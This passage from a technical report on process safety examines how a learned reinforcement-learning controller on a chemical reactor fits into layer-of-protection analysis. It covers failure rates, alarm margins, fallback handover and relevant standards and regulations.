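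ISA published *Functional Safety: Low Integrity Protection Layers* (ANSI/ISA-84.91.03-2025) in late 2025. A low-integrity protection layer is an instrumented safeguard with a risk reduction factor of 10 or less that the company has not built as part of a safety instrumented system (SIS). The committee avoided the term "basic process control system" (BPCS) because, according to SIS-TECH, people often confuse it with the control system as a whole.

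Companies have to identify these layers, write requirements for them, test them, manage bypasses and changes, and keep records. This is less work than a SIF requires, and Marszal notes that it does not necessarily include a SIL calculation.

Compliance with the standard is voluntary, and Processing Magazine reports that regulators do not usually check for it in advance. After an accident, though, investigators may ask why a company did not follow it or do something equivalent. SIS-TECH, however, describes the standard as enforceable under process safety regulations.

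The standard makes it harder to claim a factor of 10 for a function that nobody tests, and it does not raise the limit above 10. A company that claimed the credit for a learned controller would have to treat each retraining as a change to a safeguard, with a review and a new test.

### Crediting the learned controller

The reactor's LOPA is still a factor of 10 short of its target. The learned controller may look like the missing layer, since it has held the outlet near 390 °C for months and lowers the inlet setpoint whenever the outlet gets too hot. If the team gives it a PFD of 0.1, the sum becomes

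0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 10⁻⁵ per year,

which meets the target exactly.

Clause 9.3.4 forbids this credit. The BPCS caused the event, so the team may count only one BPCS layer, and it has already counted the alarm. Counting the controller instead of the alarm would not help, because clause 9.3.5 requires the layer to be independent of the cause. The controller sends a setpoint to the heater loop, but in this scenario that loop has failed with its valve open, so lowering the setpoint would have no effect.

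The team cannot use the controller's good record to lower the frequency of the cause either. Better control may well reduce upsets, but under clause 8.2.2 the team cannot assume a dangerous failure rate below 10⁻⁵ per hour for the BPCS.

The case for crediting the controller is stronger when the cause lies outside the BPCS, for example when a supplier delivers a richer feed. Clause 9.3.4 then allows two BPCS layers, which could be the alarm and the controller. They would need separate thermometers, and the controller would have to be running whenever a rich feed could arrive. The company would also have to show that the controller can stop this particular temperature rise, not just that it performs well on average, and that it can do so without the wrong-way behaviour that a sudden cut in the inlet temperature can cause. A fixed function that reduces the reactant flow at a set temperature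 would be much easier to test.

The table compares several ways to reach 10⁻⁵ per year on paper in the original scenario.

| Change to the LOPA | Effect on the sum | Does it reduce the real risk? |
|---|---|---|
| Credit the learned controller | Another factor of 0.1 | No, because it acts through the failed loop |
| Assume that the loop fails once in 100 years | 0.01 per year instead of 0.1 | No, unless the company rebuilds the loop to IEC 61511 |
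| Assume that nobody is nearby 90% of the time | Another factor of 0.1 | No, and the alarm may send an operator to the reactor |
| Improve the SIF | 0.001 instead of 0.01 | Yes, if people also test and maintain it well enough |
| Add a separate hardwired trip | Another factor of 0.1 | Yes, if it is independent of the loop, the alarm and the SIF |
| Limit the heater's power | Removes this cause | Yes, if the limit holds in every operating mode |

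The assumption that nobody is nearby is called a conditional modifier. Bridges and colleagues have seen teams add such factors to "cook" a result that missed its target, and they advise against using them at all. Beedle thinks leaving them out can distort priorities, because a vessel in a remote area would look as dangerous as a heater that an operator has to light by hand. He would apply them only after the engineered safeguards, and would review any LOPA in which they supply more than 20–30% of the risk reduction.

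By Purdue University's credits, improving the SIF tenfold means moving from SIL 2 to SIL 3. That may take extra sensors and valves, and Kenexis says engineers try to avoid designing a SIF to SIL 3. A hardwired trip could be simpler, perhaps using its own thermometer and relay to cut off the heater's energy supply through a separate valve. It should not share the SIF's logic solver, because a solver failure could disable both.

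Limiting the heater's power would be better still if the process allowed it. If each degree at the inlet can raise the outlet by up to 4 °C, a heater that could warm the feed by at most 15 °C above normal would keep the outlet at or below 450 °C on an ordinary feed. But the reactor may need a more powerful heater for start-up, and a mechanical stop that workers removed for each start-up would give no protection during that time.

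Beedle found a solution of this kind for a vessel that a pump could overfill and burst. The LOPA required a SIL 2 trip, but a smaller pump impeller would prevent the accident altogether by keeping the pressure too low to burst the vessel.

He also estimates how much such improvements are worth. If an accident that could kill one person has a frequency of 10⁻⁴ per year, spending about £80,000 more to reduce the risk may be justified. At 10⁻⁵ per year, the figure falls to about £4,000. These are British figures for a typical case, but they suggest that closing the reactor's tenfold gap is worth some engineering work and that a further tenfold improvement probably would not be.

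In the example, reducing 0.1 failures per year to 10⁻⁵ accidents per year requires a total risk reduction factor of 10,000. If instruments alone have to provide more than this, clauses 9.2.5 to 9.2.7 of the standard require the company to look first for a safer process or a safeguard that does not depend on instruments. As a last resort, the company may rely on instruments, but it must then calculate how their failures could be connected. Kenexis often does this work for hydrocrackers, where only instruments protect against a runaway reaction.

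### How far to trust the result

Bridges and colleagues warn that each number in a LOPA may be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction, so the result is accurate to an order of magnitude at best. The errors may not cancel, because the same managers, technicians and operators look after all the safeguards. If maintenance is poor, every PFD estimate may be too low at once. They consider any calculated frequency below 10⁻⁴ per year "meaningless", since human errors that affect several safeguards will probably dominate.

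Bridges and colleagues support this with accident data from nuclear power. Licensing studies predicted one core meltdown per million reactor-years. Bridges and colleagues count five published meltdowns in about 9,000 reactor-years, which is more than 500 times the predicted rate. They add three unpublished meltdowns but give no source for them. The comparison is rough because it combines reactors of different designs in different countries, but those differences seem unlikely to explain such a large gap.

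Beedle worries more that LOPA overstates risk. For his overfilled vessel, he compared a strict LOPA with one that used more realistic assumptions about loop failures, operators and independence. The strict version gave 10⁻⁵ deaths per year and the realistic one 2.5 × 10⁻⁹, which is 4,000 times lower. However, the lower figure comes from multiplying many small probabilities, and Bridges and colleagues trust the method least in such cases. Beedle wants teams to remember the possible margin before spending money on a higher SIL, but he does not propose relaxing the rules.

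The reactor's target of 10⁻⁵ per year is below the level that Bridges and colleagues consider meaningful, so no LOPA could prove that the reactor meets it. They recommend using LOPA to compare options rather than relying on its absolute numbers. Comparisons also require care, because crediting the learned controller and adding a hardwired trip give the same calculated result, but only the trip can still act when the heater loop has failed.

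## The learned controller as a cause of demands on alarms and trips

The learned controller has to appear in the LOPA because it can start an accident itself, even though it cannot count as a safeguard against a failure of the example reactor's heater loop. If it writes too high an inlet setpoint, the heater loop follows it and the outlet gets hotter until the alarm sounds at 410 °C. This is a demand on the alarm, an occasion on which a protection layer has to act. If the operator does not respond in time, the outlet temperature reaches 435 °C and places a demand on the SIF.

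The team therefore needs another scenario, with the controller as the initiating event, unless it treats the controller as part of the heater loop. In that case, the loop's 0.1 failures per year would have to include the controller's mistakes, because, as Bridges and colleagues stress, the frequency of a cause has to cover everything inside its boundary. Either way, the team has to estimate how often the controller will go wrong.

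### How a learned controller goes wrong

A learned controller can take a wrong action in a state that its training did not cover. It keeps writing outputs that look normal and reports no error. Suppose the simulator modelled only aged catalyst, but the reactor has fresh catalyst, which raises the process gain from 2 to 4. After a feed change cools the outlet to 370 °C, the controller raises the inlet setpoint by 10 °C to bring the outlet back to 390 °C. The outlet reaches 410 °C instead, and the alarm sounds. A conventional controller tuned for aged catalyst might overshoot too, but an engineer could roughly estimate the overshoot from its tuning.

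Training on many random variations of the simulator helps only partly. *A Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (Bloor, del Rio Chanona and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes uncertainty about a model's parameter values from uncertainty about its structure. A simulator that treats each slice of the catalyst bed as uniform will never produce a hot spot on one side of the bed, whatever parameter values the engineers try.

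Even if the training data matches the plant at first, the plant can later change. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight partner agencies, calls this model drift and lists changes to the production process as one cause. It also says that industrial data sets seldom capture the rare situations that matter most for safety.

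Bad sensor readings cause a different kind of mistake. A simple conventional loop uses one measurement, while a learned controller may use dozens, and an error in any of them can lead to a wrong control action. Suppose a technician takes the feed analyser out of service for calibration and its reading drops to zero. The controller responds as if the feed contained almost no reactant and heats the inlet to compensate. The outlet thermometer is still correct, but its reading now conflicts with the analyser's, and the controller's training may never have included that conflict.

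The controller's output can also go stale. If its server stops or the network fails, the BPCS may keep the last setpoint it received. Nothing looks wrong at first, because that setpoint was sensible when the controller wrote it. If a richer feed then heats the outlet by 0.5 °C per minute, the outlet rises from 390 °C to 410 °C in 40 minutes without correction. Engineers usually guard against this with a heartbeat, a number that the controller changes at every step and the BPCS checks. The heartbeat can keep running after the calculation has frozen, so it is safer to generate it from the calculation itself. Delays matter too, and CISA warns that an AI system may not meet the strict timing that control requires, particularly when it runs in the cloud.

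Finally, the controller may work as trained and still cause demands by spending much of its time just under the alarm limit or at the end of its inlet range. A search for faults would find nothing in either case, because no component has failed.

### Why hardware failure rates do not describe these faults

Hardware fails more or less at random. If two in a hundred similar valves stick each year, about as many will probably stick next year, and technicians can find and replace them. Reliability engineers use such counts to calculate failure rates.

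A fault in a learned rule is systematic. It is present from the day training ends and acts whenever the plant meets the conditions that trigger it. Most finished controllers give the same output for the same inputs every time. Restarting the controller does not remove the fault, and a backup server running the same software would produce the same error at the same moment. Repeating the same hundred test cases every year will give the same results and will not reveal a dangerous case outside that set.

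The frequency therefore depends on the plant as much as on the controller. For each type of unusual condition, it is

frequency of the condition × chance that the controller handles it dangerously.

As an illustration, suppose an unusual feed arrives twice a year and the controller mishandles one in ten such feeds. That is 0.2 failures per year. If the company then changes supplier and unusual feeds arrive every month, the rate rises to 1.2 per year, even though the controller has not changed.

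| Failure mode | What determines how often it happens |
|---|---|
| Wrong action in an unfamiliar state | How often the plant enters such states, and how many of them the controller handles badly |
| Bad sensor input | How often any of the inputs fails, and whether the BPCS rejects the bad value |
| Stale output | How often the server, software or network stops, and how soon the BPCS notices |
| Sustained operation at a constraint | The share of the year spent there, and how often disturbances arrive |

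Hardware data can help with the middle two rows, because sensors and servers do fail at random. The data give the frequency of the bad reading or the stopped server, but not the chance that the controller or the BPCS will respond to it dangerously.

An unusual feed can trigger the controller's fault, so the two are not independent. A LOPA team would count the same condition twice if it assumed that the controller fails 0.1 times a year and multiplied this by the 5% of the year when unusual feeds arrive, to get 0.005. Bridges and colleagues describe this mistake with a water pipe in Houston that electric heating protects from frost. The power fails once a year, and freezing weather lasts one week a year. Multiplying the two gives about 0.02 freezes a year, but if the freezing weather causes the power failure, the pipe freezes about once a year.

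Conventional loops also have systematic faults caused by human error, such as bad tuning or a wrongly configured input, and the usual figure of 0.1 per year is meant to cover them. That figure rests on decades of experience with many thousands of conventional loops, and learned controllers have no comparable record. Under IEC 61511, 0.1 per year is the lowest rate a team may assume for a learned controller, and the company needs evidence to justify it.

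### How many years it takes to support 0.1 per year

Suppose a controller fails at a constant rate of λ times a year. The chance that it runs for n years without a failure is e^(−λn). The 95% upper bound is the rate at which a record this clean would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

e^(−λn) = 0.05, so λ = 2.996/n, or about 3/n.

Higher rates are hard to reconcile with the record, while lower ones remain possible.

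| Time without a failure | 95% upper bound on the rate |
|---|---|
| 35 days | 31 per year |
| 1 year | 3 per year |
| 4 years | 0.75 per year |
| 10 years | 0.3 per year |
| 30 years | 0.1 per year |

Supporting an assumed failure rate of 0.1 per year takes 30 years of operation without a failure. After a single failure, the upper bound on the rate becomes about 4.7/n, where n is the number of years of operation, and the required period lengthens to 47 years. Even an assumed rate of one failure per year requires three years without a failure.

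Counting decisions instead of years does not tighten the bound. A controller that makes one recommendation every 15 minutes makes about 17,500 in six months. If none is dangerous, the bound is 3/17,500, or 0.00017 per recommendation. At about 35,000 recommendations a year, that is 6 per year, the same as 3 divided by half a year.

A company with ten similar reactors could collect 30 reactor-years of operation in three years. The pooled record is useful if the reactors see a variety of feeds and upsets. It is weaker if all ten get their feed from the same supplier, because they may not yet have received the feed that triggers a shared fault. A simulator can produce 30 years of operation in an afternoon and is an excellent way to find faults, but the resulting bound applies only to the simulated plant.

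The calculation also assumes that the controller stays the same. Bloor and colleagues describe a method for biological processes in which training begins on an approximate model and continues on the real process. In the work they cite, this method handled model errors better than a form of model predictive control. But because training continues, the controller running in the third year is not the one that produced the first two years of evidence. The count of years should restart after an update unless the company can show that the update left the relevant behaviour unchanged.

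Someone also has to record the controller's failures. If the controller drives the outlet to 412 °C and the operator takes over without stopping the plant, a production report may not mention the event, but it counts as a controller failure in the LOPA. Bridges and colleagues think that companies should see 20 to 100 reported near misses for every accident that causes a loss, and they put the industry's actual ratio at about 2. At a plant with poor reporting, an empty record is therefore weak evidence that the controller rarely fails.

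Once a team has adopted a failure rate, the plant has to do the maintenance that keeps it valid. Bridges and colleagues find that some companies maintain their safeguards carefully but neglect the equipment and tasks whose failure starts the scenario. For a learned controller, that maintenance would include calibrating every sensor it uses and checking that its server and heartbeat signal work.

### The record at ENEOS Materials

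The learned controller on the butadiene tower at ENEOS Materials' Yokkaichi works has a good record, but on a selected task. According to Control Global, the team chose a task that conventional loops and advanced process control had not fully solved, and left alone the tasks those methods already handled well.

Yokogawa and the Japanese research university NAIST jointly developed the controller's algorithm in 2018. According to Yokogawa (2022), it can find a robust rule in a limited number of trials. After the simulator training, engineers checked the controller's actions for safety and energy savings, and returned it to training if its behaviour was hard to explain or the saving was unclear.

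Operators entered the controller's recommendations by hand for six months. The controller then ran the tower directly in a 35-day test from 17 January to 21 February 2022, and the tower made no off-specification product. Over the following year, the controller handled seasonal temperature changes of about 40 °C and daily changes in the feed. ENEOS Materials formally adopted it in March 2023, after what Yokogawa (2023) calls a successful field test of almost a year.

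The controller has been in operation for more than four years, including regular shutdowns and maintenance. Yoshiro Sakura, a production technology manager at ENEOS Materials, reported no model-related problems in that time. Rule-based limits restrict what the controller may do, in addition to the plant's alarms and interlocks, and Sakura said the model "was never the only safety barrier".

Control Global's sponsored article covers a talk at Yokogawa's users' conference, and the other accounts are company announcements, so none is an independent evaluation. The article also does not define what counts as a model-related problem or give the number of alarms and operator takeovers over the four years, which a safety analyst would want to know.

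Even if the record is as Sakura describes it, four years without a failure put an upper bound of only about 0.75 per year on the failure rate, or one failure every 16 months. The true rate may be much lower. A controller averaging one failure every ten years would have a 67% chance of running four years without one, so the record is consistent with a rate of 0.1 per year but does not establish it.

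In the example reactor, with the alarm and the SIF as safeguards, a controller that starts the scenario 0.1 times a year leads to 10⁻⁴ accidents per year, which is the same as for the failed heater loop and ten times the target. At 0.75 times a year, the result is 7.5 × 10⁻⁴ accidents per year, or 75 times the target. The reactor's team could not simply use the 0.75 figure, because it is for a different controller on a process that does not run away, and their own controller has no operating record on its first day.

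The ENEOS approach is still sensible to copy. If operators can reject the controller's recommendations for the first six months, a company can discover bad actions before they reach a valve. Because the conventional protections stayed in place, the tower's safety did not depend on proving a low failure rate for the controller.

### More demands from running closer to a limit

A controller can increase the number of demands without failing. In the example, suppose disturbances big enough to raise the outlet temperature by 45 °C occur once in ten years, and that the frequency doubles for every 5 °C reduction in disturbance size. The table shows how often disturbances would reach the alarm limit, and how often they would reach the trip setting if the operator did nothing. All the numbers are illustrative.

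| Normal outlet temperature | Reaches 410 °C | Would reach 435 °C without a response |
|---|---|---|
| 390 °C | 3 times a year | 0.1 times a year |
| 395 °C | 6 times a year | 0.2 times a year |
| 400 °C | 13 times a year | 0.4 times a year |

At 400 °C the reactor still complies with its 24-hour IOW limit, and every safeguard is as reliable as before. But the calculated accident frequency has quadrupled because disturbances are now more frequent than the 0.1 a year assumed in the LOPA. Testing the SIF would not reveal this. The team has to recalculate the scenario whenever the controller's target changes, and the company has to compare the assumed number of demands with the actual number.

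The way engineers train the controller can build in such demands. Bloor and colleagues write a typical constraint as a requirement that, at each step, the process stay within its limits with a probability of at least 1 − δ. If δ is 0.001 and the controller acts once a minute, the constraint allows the process to spend about 526 minutes a year, or nearly nine hours, above the limit. The constraint doesn't distinguish between a single long excursion and 526 short ones, whereas engineers count the excursions in a LOPA.

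Many reinforcement-learning methods are looser still and enforce a constraint only on average over many runs. A controller could stay well inside the limit in 99 runs, go far beyond it in the hundredth, and still satisfy the constraint. Bloor and colleagues consider enforcement on average insufficient for most engineering systems.

### When demands come more often than tests

The usual LOPA sum multiplies the number of demands by the PFD. This breaks down when demands are frequent. Bridges and colleagues give the example of a safeguard with a PFD of 0.01 that technicians test once a year and that faces ten demands a year. The usual sum gives

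10 × 0.01 = 0.1 accidents per year,

if there are no other safeguards. But a PFD of 0.01 with a yearly test corresponds to a failure rate of only

λ = 2 × PFD/T = 2 × 0.01/1 = 0.02 per year.

In this high-demand mode, the accident frequency is approximately the safeguard's own failure rate, 0.02 per year, or once in 50 years on average. The usual calculation gives one accident every ten years because it assumes that a broken safeguard stays broken until the next test and that every demand until then causes an accident. But the first accident would reveal the failure. If other safeguards remain, the team multiplies 0.02 by their PFDs.

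Bridges and colleagues use the high-demand calculation when demands are more than twice as frequent as tests. The reason is simple algebra. With D demands a year, the usual sum is D × λT/2, which exceeds λ as soon as D is greater than 2/T. A more exact formula covers both cases. If failures and demands arrive at random, the accident frequency is

λ × [1 − (1 − e^(−DT))/(DT)],

where the square bracket is the chance that a demand arrives between the failure and the next test.

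| Demands per year | Usual sum | More exact value |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0010 | 0.0010 |
| 1 | 0.010 | 0.007 |
| 2 | 0.020 | 0.011 |
| 10 | 0.100 | 0.018 |

Even by the more exact formula, an increase from 0.1 to 10 demands a year makes accidents about 18 times more frequent, so the correction does not justify accepting more demands. The same equipment also rates lower on the scale for continuous functions. Its PFD of 0.01 is on the border between SIL 1 and SIL 2, but its failure rate of 0.02 a year is 2.3 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, which is in the SIL 1 range.

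The correction also does not apply to the operator, because an operator who misses one alarm may well respond to the next, whereas a stuck valve stays stuck. If operators miss one alarm in ten and the alarm faces ten real demands a year, about one demand a year will pass to the SIF. So a controller that often pushes the outlet over 410 °C also increases the demands on the trip, even though the operator has the first chance to correct each excursion.

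Frequent demands have some value as tests of the SIF, because a successful trip shows that it works. But they are poor tests, because they expose a failed SIF only when the reactor is already overheating.

### What standards and guidance ask for

ISO/IEC TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), is the main international document on AI and safety functions. It covers AI inside a safety function, AI as a tool for designing safety functions, and conventional safety functions that protect equipment under AI control. The example reactor belongs to the last group because its SIF contains no learned software. As a technical report, TR 5469 describes methods and risks but sets no requirements, so a company cannot comply with it as it would with IEC 61511.

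A series called TS 22440 is meant to supply the requirements. BSI, the British standards body, says that its scope is unchanged from the original document. DIN, the German standards institute, lists Part 1 as a project on its page *Artificial intelligence* and says that companies should use the requirements together with existing functional-safety standards. Part 3, which contains worked examples, was still a committee draft when its comment period closed in April 2026, according to ISO/IEC's entry for *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*.

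CISA's guidance of December 2025 is more practical, though voluntary. It recommends adding the AI system's failure states to companies' existing safety procedures, including how to bypass or replace the system. It also recommends logging the system's inputs and outputs and setting thresholds at which conventional automation takes over. The fallback line in the example serves this last purpose. The agencies say that large language models, the technology behind chatbots, "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in such plants.

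CISA's advice to limit AI's active control of equipment without a human in the loop is harder to reconcile with the ENEOS deployment. Taken literally, it would remove most of the benefit of a learned controller, since one that acts every minute would need 1,440 approvals a day, and the person giving them would soon stop reading the requests. For systems that update control logic, the guidance offers an alternative in which thresholds or separate sensor readings prompt human intervention. An operator can realistically take over when the outlet temperature or the controller's behaviour crosses a limit. CISA's concern is still reasonable for a fast process, because a problem can escalate before the operator notices it.

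#### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act's main technical duties apply to AI systems it classes as high-risk, including certain safety components. An amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026 changed both the dates and the definition. Duties for the uses listed in Annex III now start on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, according to a summary by the law firm Orrick, *EU AI Act Update* (2026). Duties for AI in products covered by the other EU safety laws listed in Annex I start on 2 August 2028.

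Annex III of the EU AI Act includes safety components of critical infrastructure, but a chemical reactor would not normally count as critical infrastructure. *Recital 55 Classification of high-risk AI systems in critical infrastructure* (ai-act-law.eu) lists the sectors as digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. A controller might instead come under the Act through Annex I, as a safety component of a product that needs an outside safety assessment. For machinery, the amendment removes most of the Act's direct duties and directs the European Commission to add requirements for high-risk AI to the Machinery Regulation.

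Two new provisions, which apply from August 2028, determine whether a learned controller is a safety component. The first, as given in Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), excludes systems used solely for non-safety aspects of purposes such as performance optimisation and automation. A supplier could describe the reactor's controller in those terms, and a recital in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) lets the supplier define a system's intended purpose. But the second provision overrides the exclusion for any system whose failure would endanger health and safety.

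The reactor's LOPA lists a wrong setpoint from the controller as the initiating event of a scenario in which the vessel bursts and a worker dies. This would make it difficult for a supplier to argue that the alarm and the trip remove the danger.

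## How far the controller should stay from the alarm

The example reactor's alarm limit is 410 °C, which gives the operator 10 minutes before the trip. A learned controller that keeps the outlet temperature too close to this limit will set off the alarm when nothing is wrong, while staying too far below it reduces production.

No standard appears to give a number for how far the controller should stay from the alarm. *The Role of Process History in Reducing False Alarms* (Mahoney, Koltsova and Brooks, 2016) notes that even EEMUA's alarm guide and IEC 62682 offer little detail on how to set alarm limits. *Operational Limits*, a 2026 guide from the control-system supplier Emerson, describes the band between alarm and trip as a safety margin and recommends tracking how often the process enters it and how long it stays there, but gives no figure. Engineers therefore have to derive the distance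 from normal temperature variation, the disagreement between thermometers and the time a fallback system needs.

### Counting crossings of the alarm limit

The outlet temperature fluctuates around its average even when all the equipment works. A formula that Rice published in 1945 predicts how often a fluctuating quantity rises through a limit:

rate = v₀ × exp(−k²/2).

Here k is the distance from the average temperature to the limit, in standard deviations, and v₀ is the number of times per hour that the temperature rises through its average. Engineers can count v₀ from a temperature record or calculate it as σ′/(2πσ), where σ is the standard deviation of the temperature and σ′ is the standard deviation of its rate of change.

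Suppose that v₀ is 6 per hour, σ is 3 °C, and the company accepts one alarm a month (720 hours) from ordinary variation. These numbers are illustrative, like all the reactor's figures. Then

6 × exp(−k²/2) = 1/720, so k = √(2 × ln 4320) = 4.09.

The average has to stay at least 4.09 standard deviations below the alarm limit. With a standard deviation of 3 °C, that is 12.3 °C, so the average can be at most 397.7 °C. If a better controller reduced the standard deviation to 1.5 °C, the average could be as high as 403.9 °C and still keep the required distance from the alarm. The standard IOW limit, a 24-hour average of 400 °C, would then be the tighter limit.

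The permitted average depends most on the standard deviation. If the standard deviation is actually 3.5 °C, an average of 397.7 °C produces about nine alarms a month. Doubling v₀ lowers the permitted average by only 0.5 °C, and allowing one alarm a year instead of one a month lowers it by 1.7 °C.

Poor data can distort both inputs. Emerson warns that historians, the databases in which plants store their measurements, often compress the data, which can remove small swings. Mahoney and colleagues used readings taken every ten minutes, which suits a review of alarm limits. But the example's temperature completes an average cycle in ten minutes, so such readings would miss many of its crossings. Electrical noise has the opposite effect, adding more crossings the faster the system samples the signal. Kratz (2006) explains in *Level crossings and other level functionals of stationary Gaussian processes*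 that the expected number of crossings is finite only if the signal is smooth enough. The thermowell does some of this smoothing, and a filter can do the rest.

The formula gives an average rate, but the alarms may still come in bursts. *Exact Variance and Fano Factor for Arbitrary Level Crossings in Stationary Gaussian Processes* (Rawat, Morone and colleagues, 2026) shows that one large, slow excursion can cross a limit several times in quick succession. The alarm's 2 °C deadband merges many of these crossings into one alarm. When the limit is many standard deviations away, crossings become rare and independent. With an average of one alarm a month, about 8% of months would then have three or more, so one such month is weak evidence that the margin is too small.

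The alarm also has its own thermometer. If it reads 2 °C higher than the controller's, the controller has to keep its own reading 2 °C lower, at 395.7 °C. Engineers can measure this difference by comparing the two thermometers over a few weeks. They should not subtract the 5 °C of uncertainty again, because the alarm calculation already includes it to cover the opposite error, an alarm thermometer that reads low. The deadband needs no separate allowance while the average is far below 408 °C, where the alarm clears. The figures below assume that the thermometers agree.

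### Variation that is not normal

This form of Rice's formula assumes that the temperature is normally distributed. At k = 4.09, the temperature would then be above the limit about 0.002% of the time, or roughly one minute a month.

Cantelli's inequality does not depend on the shape of the distribution. For any quantity with a finite standard deviation,

P(T ≥ average + kσ) ≤ 1/(1 + k²).

At k = 4.09, the inequality guarantees only that the temperature is above the limit less than 5.6% of the time, which could be 40 hours a month. Guaranteeing 0.002% would require a margin of more than 200 standard deviations, or over 600 °C. The inequality is useless for choosing a margin, but it shows how much the 12.3 °C margin depends on assuming a normal distribution.

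Real plants usually lie somewhere between the two figures. Suppose the standard deviation is 3 °C for 99% of the time and 6 °C for the other 1%, when operators are changing the feed. The overall standard deviation rises only to 3.04 °C, a change nobody would notice. But the seven hours of feed changes each month add about five alarms to the one the company accepted. Statisticians call such a distribution heavy-tailed, because large deviations are more common than in a normal distribution with the same standard deviation.

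Engineers can check for heavy tails without waiting for alarms by counting crossings of lower temperatures. With an average of 390 °C and a standard deviation of 3 °C, the formula predicts 48 crossings of 399 °C a month and one or two of 402 °C. If the record contains ten crossings of 402 °C, the formula also underestimates crossings of 410 °C. The record has to come from the learned controller, since the old one may have produced a different pattern.

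### Upsets and faults

Ordinary variation causes only some of the alarms. The table also includes the larger disturbances from the earlier example, which are twice as frequent for every 5 °C reduction in size.

| Average outlet temperature | Alarms a year from ordinary variation | Alarms a year from larger disturbances | Times a year the outlet would reach 435 °C without a response |
|---|---|---|---|
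| 390 °C | Almost none | 3 | 0.10 |
| 392.7 °C | Almost none | 5 | 0.15 |
| 397.7 °C | 12 | 9 | 0.29 |
| 400 °C | 200 | 13 | 0.40 |

As the average temperature gets closer to the alarm limit, alarms from ordinary variation increase very steeply, while alarms from disturbances increase slowly. Ordinary variation almost never causes a trip. The formula predicts that, with an average of 397.7 °C, ordinary variation would bring the temperature to 435 °C less than once in 10²⁸ years, but a stuck valve or an unusual feed could do it within a few years.

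Steadier control may therefore seem to justify a higher average temperature than it actually does. With a standard deviation of 1.5 °C and an average of 400 °C, ordinary variation would cause almost no alarms, but the outlet temperature would still rise toward the trip setting 0.4 times a year.

Engineers can estimate the effect of disturbances on a real plant by replaying recorded upsets. Mahoney and colleagues recommend using at least a year of history to include seasonal changes, with controller outputs and setpoints as well as measurements. They remove trips and shutdowns because they want to describe normal operation, but a replay needs those periods.

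The simplest replay adds each recorded temperature rise to the proposed average and counts how many of the results cross the limit. This is crude, because the old controller's actions affected those rises. A better replay runs the learned controller in a simulator with the recorded disturbances, such as feed composition and flow, as inputs. The engineers should first run the simulator with the old controller and check that it reproduces the recorded temperatures.

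An upset that happens once in ten years has a 90% chance of being absent from a year of records. Mahoney and colleagues note that normal rates of change are smaller than those in a real upset, so quiet periods can't substitute for the missing upsets. The replay therefore also needs some invented faults, such as a heater valve that sticks open during a rich feed.

### A fallback line at 405 °C

The fallback line is the temperature at which the BPCS disconnects the learned controller and switches to conventional control. A fallback line at 405 °C leaves the conventional controller 2.5 minutes before the alarm if the outlet is rising at 2 °C per minute.

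Ordinary variation can also push the outlet temperature over the fallback line. If the average stayed at 397.7 °C, the outlet would cross 405 °C seven or eight times a day. To limit these false handovers to one a month, the company has to lower the average by the same 5 °C, to 392.7 °C. If it accepted one a week, the average could be 393.8 °C.

In the worst case, conventional control has only 2.5 minutes to act, and the alarm would probably still sound because the outlet keeps responding to earlier inlet temperatures for several minutes. If the controller's mistake raises the outlet by only 0.5 °C per minute, conventional control has 10 minutes and a good chance of preventing the alarm. The line also doesn't help if the heater loop fails, since both controllers act through that loop.

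The handover helps the operator even when it comes too late to prevent the alarm, because the BPCS has already taken the first step in the planned alarm response, which is to switch to conventional control. The operator then knows that the temperature is high despite conventional control and can look for a fault in the plant. If the handover took place at 410 °C instead, the operator would have to diagnose the fault while the reactor was still responding to the change of controller.

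A high temperature is a late sign of trouble, so the fallback logic also needs other triggers, such as a stopped heartbeat, an invalid input, a feed outside the training range, or a mismatch between the controller's temperature reading and the SIF's. The guidance from CISA and its partners also recommends behavioural analytics to detect problems in a model, according to SC Media's *CISA issues joint guidance on secure use of AI in OT systems*. On the reactor, that might mean a handover when the controller starts making much larger moves than usual.

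A rate-of-rise trigger is of limited use. In the example, the rate of change from ordinary fluctuations has a standard deviation of 2π × 0.1 × 3 = 1.9 °C per minute, so a trigger at 2 °C per minute would act constantly. To avoid this, the logic would have to average the rate over about ten minutes, and a fast rise would pass the alarm before then.

An early example of automatic fallback is the AI system that controlled cooling in Google's data centres from the cloud. DeepMind (2018), Google's AI laboratory, reported that the system switched to a neutral state if it violated a safety constraint. Operators could also return to the site's ordinary rules at any time. According to Google's *Safety-first AI for autonomous data center cooling and industrial control*, the system discarded actions in which it had low confidence, and the local control system checked each instruction against its own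 constraints.

Newer systems, including the one on the ENEOS tower, have similar restraints. *Safety Guardrails*, a page by the supplier RLCore on its reinforcement-learning controller, lists setpoint ranges, limits on the change per step, limits on process variables, operator alarms and an on-off button. None of these accounts gives a distance between a fallback limit and an alarm.

A data centre also has a simple neutral state, since it can usually cool its servers more than necessary by using some extra energy. The reactor does not, because a sudden cut in the inlet temperature can cause wrong-way behaviour.

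### Handing over without a jump

Engineers use bumpless transfer to avoid a sudden change at the handover. The output of a typical conventional controller is the sum of a term proportional to the present error and an integral term that accumulates past errors. If the integral term keeps accumulating while the controller is disconnected, the output may be 10 °C away from the current inlet setpoint when the controller takes over.

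To prevent this, the BPCS keeps recalculating the integral part I while the learned controller is running:

I = u − K × e,

where u is the inlet setpoint that the learned controller is writing, e is the target minus the actual outlet temperature, and K is the conventional controller's own gain. Suppose the inlet setpoint is 5 °C above its usual value, the outlet is 15 °C too hot and K is 0.2. The proportional part is then −3 °C, so the BPCS sets the integral part to +8 °C and the output starts at +5 °C, exactly where the learned controller left it. The integral then shrinks for as long as the outlet is too hot, and the inlet setpoint comes down gradually.

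The drawback is that the conventional controller starts from a setpoint that may have caused the problem. The BPCS can instead ramp the setpoint down towards the last value that held the outlet steady, and a simulation can show how fast it can do so without causing wrong-way behaviour.

An operator should reconnect the learned controller after finding the cause of the handover. If the BPCS reconnected it automatically as soon as the outlet fell below 405 °C, the two controllers could alternate for hours. The false handovers have some value because they test the conventional loop about once a month, and a loop that runs only in emergencies may be badly tuned when it is needed.

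### From an average to a clamp

The controller writes the inlet setpoint, so engineers have to translate the permitted outlet average into a clamp on the inlet. In steady running,

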